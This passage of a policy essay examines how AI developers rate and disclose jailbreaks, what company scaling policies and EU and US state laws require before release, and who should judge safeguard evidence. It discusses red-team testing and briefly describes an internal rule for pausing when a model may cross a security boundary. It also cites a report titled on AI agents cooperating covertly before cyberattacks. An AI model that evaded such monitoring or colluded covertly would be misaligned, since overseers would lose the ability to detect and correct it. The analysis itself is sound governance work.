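A developer that rates jailbreaks of its own models has a reason to rate them low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that companies like to boast about surviving outside tests, so admitting to a serious jailbreak hurts their reputation. They write that companies dispute the severity of reports even from FAR.AI, which Gleave runs. Anthropic's rule against lowering a rating does not solve this, because a developer can make the initial rating low.

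Barton-Cooper and Gleave nevertheless support the CJS framework because a public scale makes a developer's grading easier to challenge. They want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics. In the longer term, they propose an outside clearinghouse that would grade reports, alert every affected company and coordinate repairs. The CERT Coordination Center has handled software flaws in a similar way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released a tool that sends the center reports of AI flaws.

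An outside grader would need a lot of help from the developer. To score capability gain, the grader would have to know what the model can do without safeguards, and usually only the developer can provide a version without them.

The framework also covers only cyber misuse, and its scoring would have to change to cover biology. Its rating for capability gain depends heavily on whether the output helps experts, so a jailbreak that helps only novices scores lower. In biology, novices are the main concern in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's release arguments. A scale for biological jailbreaks would have to give full weight to help that lets a novice carry out an attack.

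### The reporting programme and wider adoption

Anthropic's HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is unusually open. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other companies whose models have the same weakness. But participants in Anthropic's bounty for biological and similar jailbreaks need the company's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even after it has been fixed.

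However, the cyber programme pays nothing, so a lack of serious reports would be weak evidence that Fable 5 is secure. The most useful results Anthropic could publish are the number of reports at each CJS level and how long the repairs took.

Researchers also need to trust that someone will deal with their reports. In December 2026, iGuRu.gr reported a researcher's complaint that a jailbreak Anthropic had marked as resolved still works. He had described several methods in July, together with people from the CERT centre's parent institute. He also says that Anthropic does not answer emails about its mistakes. The article gives only his side.

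Other companies have shown some interest in a common scale. According to Quartz (2026), Amazon, Microsoft and Google are partners in drafting Anthropic's scale. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members also include OpenAI, proposed another rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that this system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to three of Anthropic's criteria. A proposal from the Forum should carry more weight across the industry than one company's draft, but it does not commit members to publishing ratings for jailbreaks of their own models.

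The US government's position is less clear. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier models' capabilities but was not releasing it. The public therefore cannot tell whether the framework includes a severity scale, or which jailbreaks officials would now consider serious enough to take a model offline.

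## What company policies and laws require before release

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy on when a model needs safeguards and how the company decides whether those safeguards are good enough. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have added legal duties. Nearly all of these rules require the developer to assess the risk and record its reasoning, but none sets a measurable level of jailbreak resistance that a model must reach before public release.

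### How the three companies decide

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) all require the company to justify its safeguards once a model can give a certain amount of dangerous help.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the requirement | Significant help with chemical or biological weapons | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity | A "critical capability level" in areas that include weapons and hacking |
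| What counts as enough | A strong argument that users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A safety case showing that the risk is acceptable |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| If the evidence falls short | No automatic delay, except in certain competitive situations | No release, with a possible exception if a rival has released a similar model | No general release |

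A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The developer should then have a strong case that the model's safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". A model reaches the higher threshold if it can replace the few experts able to create new weapons, and even well-funded teams should then be unlikely to jailbreak it reliably.

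Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, so its main requirements don't cover Fable 5's cyber safeguards, which led to the dispute with the government in June 2026. As a result, readers can't tell from the policy how strong those safeguards have to be.

OpenAI does cover hacking. It rates a model High if, for example, the model can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition doesn't set an acceptable probability, so yearly chances of one in a hundred and one in a million could both count as "sufficiently" small. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, similarly says of the misuse safeguards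 that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to the method of Clymer and colleagues, because the company has to write a safety case and an internal governance body has to find it adequate before general release. But the framework doesn't set a number for acceptable risk either, so that body has to judge what the red-team results mean for overall risk.

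OpenAI and Anthropic use a fixed baseline for some of their triggers. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This prevents the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about. But both companies leave room for a moving baseline when they judge whether safeguards are good enough. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic can argue that its model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. A company can therefore decide that its model needs safeguards but accept weak ones because a competitor's are weaker.

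Anthropic puts some limits on that argument. If it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve, and the company must say publicly if it thinks the absolute risk is significant. Ordinary decisions need approval only from the chief executive and one officer. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, more testing or stronger protections, but OpenAI says its leadership makes the final decision. A board committee provides oversight.

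None of the three policies lets an outsider block a release. Anthropic requires outside review of a risk report only if the trust requests it, or if the report covers a model that could largely automate AI research and its public version leaves out important information. A model that could not largely automate AI research could still be very useful to terrorists. Reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment, so their objections may arrive after the release.

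### What happens when the evidence falls short

Anthropic had a stricter rule until February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that commitment because it argued that a careful company that stopped alone would leave the field to the developers with the weakest protections.

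The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the "strong argument" standard is one of the industry recommendations. Anthropic expects to meet that standard for the lower weapons threshold but does not guarantee it. The policy requires a delay only for models that could largely automate AI research, and only when Anthropic has a clear lead or when all its competitors have strong safety measures that it has not matched.

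The worry about one company stopping alone is reasonable, but it applies more to training than to release. A company that delays a public release loses revenue, but it can stay in the field, keep doing research, and give the model to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

OpenAI's rule for Critical models is stricter as written. The 2025 framework says that OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, which it had not yet written. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity for Astra. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a two-week pause in one kind of training for models intended for release. OpenAI had also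 paused many Astra workloads but continued some Astra training under tighter security.

On 1 September, two days before the public release, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and described the required safeguards. Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold. If it does, OpenAI should have stopped all Astra training in August. Otherwise, a company can avoid stopping training by staying uncertain until its safeguards are ready.

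Outsiders also had no chance to examine the standard before OpenAI applied it, because the public learned of the standard and the verdict at the same time. The AI Security Institute advises developers to set requirements before they see test results. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework. The most useful change would be to publish the standard for a threshold before any OpenAI model is close to that threshold.

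### Anthropic's pause on general release

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

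The release pause is separate from two other delays described in the same essay, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that this was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic also restricted its own employees' use of another model while it strengthened monitoring. It has not given an end date for the release pause.

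| Question | What Anthropic has disclosed |
|---|---|
| What has it paused? | General release of new frontier models, which has pushed back some launches |
| Why? | Its misuse classifiers are not good enough for more capable models |
| Which models and which kinds of misuse? | Nothing specific |
| What is the standard? | No measure or pass mark |
| Who found the shortfall, and how large is it? | Nothing specific |
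| When will releases resume? | When the classifiers have improved |

Three weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 with safeguards that it considered strong enough for all users. Amodei's wording suggests that the next models are more dangerous and so need better classifiers. But new tests may instead have found a weakness in the existing classifiers, which Fable 5.2 might share. Anthropic could say which explanation is correct without revealing any attack, and the answer matters to anyone relying on Fable 5.2's safeguards.

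The earlier safety case example illustrates a good reason for a standard to rise with a model's abilities. An attacker's chance of success after *t* weeks was 0.002*t* without AI and 0.01*t* with an unguarded assistant. Suppose a new model doubles the second figure to 0.02*t*. The table again gives uplift in terms of the number of attempts *a* and the damage *D* from each success.

| | Chance of success after *t* weeks | Uplift |
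|---|---|---|
| Old model, evasion doubles the time for every request | 0.005*t* | 0.0282*aD* |
| New model, evasion doubles the time for every request | 0.01*t* | 0.0752*aD* |
| New model, evasion quadruples the time for every request | 0.005*t* | 0.0282*aD* |

With the same safeguards, the new model adds as much risk as the old one did without any. To keep risk at the old model's level with safeguards, the new model's safeguards must make misuse take four times as long as it would without them, instead of twice as long. Classifiers that were good enough in early November could therefore be inadequate for the next model even if nobody had found a new weakness in them.

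Anthropic's written policy promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", for a wider range of uses once a model can help create new weapons. This minimum is fixed but ambiguous, because the first bug bounty and the public demonstration tested different versions and got different results. The standard behind the November pause is apparently higher, so the public has not seen the standard that actually governs Anthropic's releases.

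The pause is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes delay a product because of weak safeguards. The company's policy did not clearly require the pause, although Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that it could pause whenever it thought that appropriate. But Anthropic could end a voluntary pause either by improving the classifiers or by lowering the standard, and outsiders could not tell which it had done. When it resumes releases, it should publish the standard and the results for both the old and new classifiers, including how long skilled people took to break each.

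In August, OpenAI described a more specific rule for its internal monitoring. If an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule is about models misbehaving in training and testing, not misuse by customers, but an auditor could check whether the company had followed it, which would not be possible with "not yet at the standard".

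### What the laws require

The European Union's rules come closest to requiring evidence that safeguards work. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements.

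Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer has to test whether its safeguards work as planned and how people could get around them. It also has to use qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for evaluators and found none. It then sends a report to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time of release. If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, it must not release the model. But the developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk, so the code doesn't ensure that they are strict.

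The state laws in California, New York and Illinois require less testing. Anthropic supported all three, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* its chief executive, Amodei, describes them as transparency laws. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). New York's law has not yet taken effect, but the state has opened registration for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 is similar but adds annual independent audits, which the law firm Morrison Foerster calls a first for a state (2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

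| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard test | Yes | No set test, but developers must publish how they assess and reduce risk | No set test | No set test |
| Outside tester | Usually | No, but developers must disclose any they used | No | An annual audit from 2028 |
| Publication | Summaries where needed, with the full report going to the AI Office | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A safety framework | A safety framework |
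| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| Approval before release | No | No | No | No |
| Status in December 2026 | Legal duties since August 2025, with EU enforcement powers from August 2026 under the Act's timetable | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

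The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. The EU can restrict or recall a model after release, but it doesn't license models beforehand.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. The threat of a fine makes the framework's promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little. A developer that promised 2,000 hours of expert red-teaming before each release could break the law by stopping at 1,900, but a violation would be hard to prove if it had promised only "appropriate" testing. Anthropic keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so California may not be able to enforce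 every promise in the policy.

The incident rules also leave out most of the evidence about safeguards. California's definition of a critical incident mainly covers actual harm, such as deaths after a theft of model weights or a loss of control. A universal jailbreak that a researcher finds and reports before anyone misuses it would not normally count. If a law required developers to report such jailbreaks confidentially, with the time each took to find and to fix, regulators would learn about failing safeguards before anyone was hurt.

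Illinois's audits could help verify what companies say about their testing, such as how many hours it lasted and whether they left out bad results. But they can't replace a test before release. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, so an annual audit might examine the first version's safeguards after the third had replaced it.

### Who should judge the evidence

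Under all of these rules, the developer decides whether to release the model. It knows the model best and can act before any regulator, as the November pause shows. But it also earns money from the release and chooses the standard for judging its own evidence. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that companies may differ greatly on what good risk assessment is, and recommends that third parties decide which safety arguments are adequate.

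In June 2026, Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other risks. The tester could be a government agency, like the one that certifies aircraft in the United States, or a private organisation that the government licenses and inspects. The government could then block a release that posed an unacceptable risk.

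Amodei's November essay goes further. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him as also favouring "blocking the training" of models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports that he wants a risk assessment whenever a company starts developing a model or using one internally. OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release, and Deutscher quotes its leaders as saying that progress past each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

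The comparison with aircraft is helpful but incomplete, because AI safeguards fail when people look for ways to defeat them, and those people get better at it. Aviation regulators can set numerical limits, such as a chance of catastrophic failure below about one in a billion per flight hour, and engineers have decades of data on how parts fail. A certificate for an AI model would have to expire, or depend on continued testing, much sooner than one for an aircraft.

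Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week training delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A compulsory test of that length would seriously burden a company that had to wait alone. If all the companies had to wait, their order would not change, although developers outside the law could catch up. Defenders and researchers would also get new models later. Much of this delay is avoidable if testers get access weeks before the planned launch, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. A threshold based on computing power would exempt most small developers, but it could miss a smaller model with dangerous capabilities.

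Investors do not seem to react badly to every delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% after the November announcement, though other news may have contributed.

A good tester needs to see the model without safeguards, the classifiers' verdicts and the details of the threat model. Each additional person with that access could leak the information or have it stolen. That risk is a reason to license and vet testers rather than do without them. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports are a reasonable example to follow, since reviewers see nearly everything and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

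Government testing can be just as hard for the public to check, since the AI Security Institute does not always name the systems it breaks. A law should therefore require government and private testers to publish enough detail for outsiders to interpret their results.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. A leading developer might well prefer tests that it can already pass and its rivals can't. Private auditors create a different problem, because if developers choose and pay their own auditors, one that fails too many models will lose customers.

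Anthropic's policy excludes outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or whose success depends entirely on continued work for AI developers. That is sensible, but few organisations have the skill to do these reviews, and several of them already work for the developers. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given "employee-like access" to METR and SecureBio, which test AI models, and to Accenture, a consulting firm that also helps businesses adopt AI. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by collecting a fee from every developer and assigning the auditors itself.

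The export-control directive that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 showed that the American government could already stop a release without a published standard or a detailed explanation. Amodei wants any power to block models limited to his four areas, with protection against political favouritism. Such a law could make government action more predictable, but only if it defined what counts as unacceptable. If it only required an agency to block "unsafe" models, officials would have as much discretion as they had in June.

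Courts could also judge a developer after harm has occurred. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness, and that federal law should mostly let states set stricter rules. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but adds that liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned. A company can't pay damages larger than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the worst disasters.

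The work is probably best divided among the developer, outside testers and a government agency. The developer would state in advance how much effort an attacker should need to defeat the safeguards, and why that makes the risk acceptable. A licensed team that the developer did not choose would attack the final safeguards and publish the result. The agency could reject a standard that was too weak, or block the release if the safeguards did not meet the standard or the testers could not finish. To guard against arbitrary decisions, the agency would have to give written reasons within a fixed time, and the developer could appeal. Deciding what risk is acceptable would still take judgement, but the developer would have to defend that judgement before the release to people who do not profit from it.
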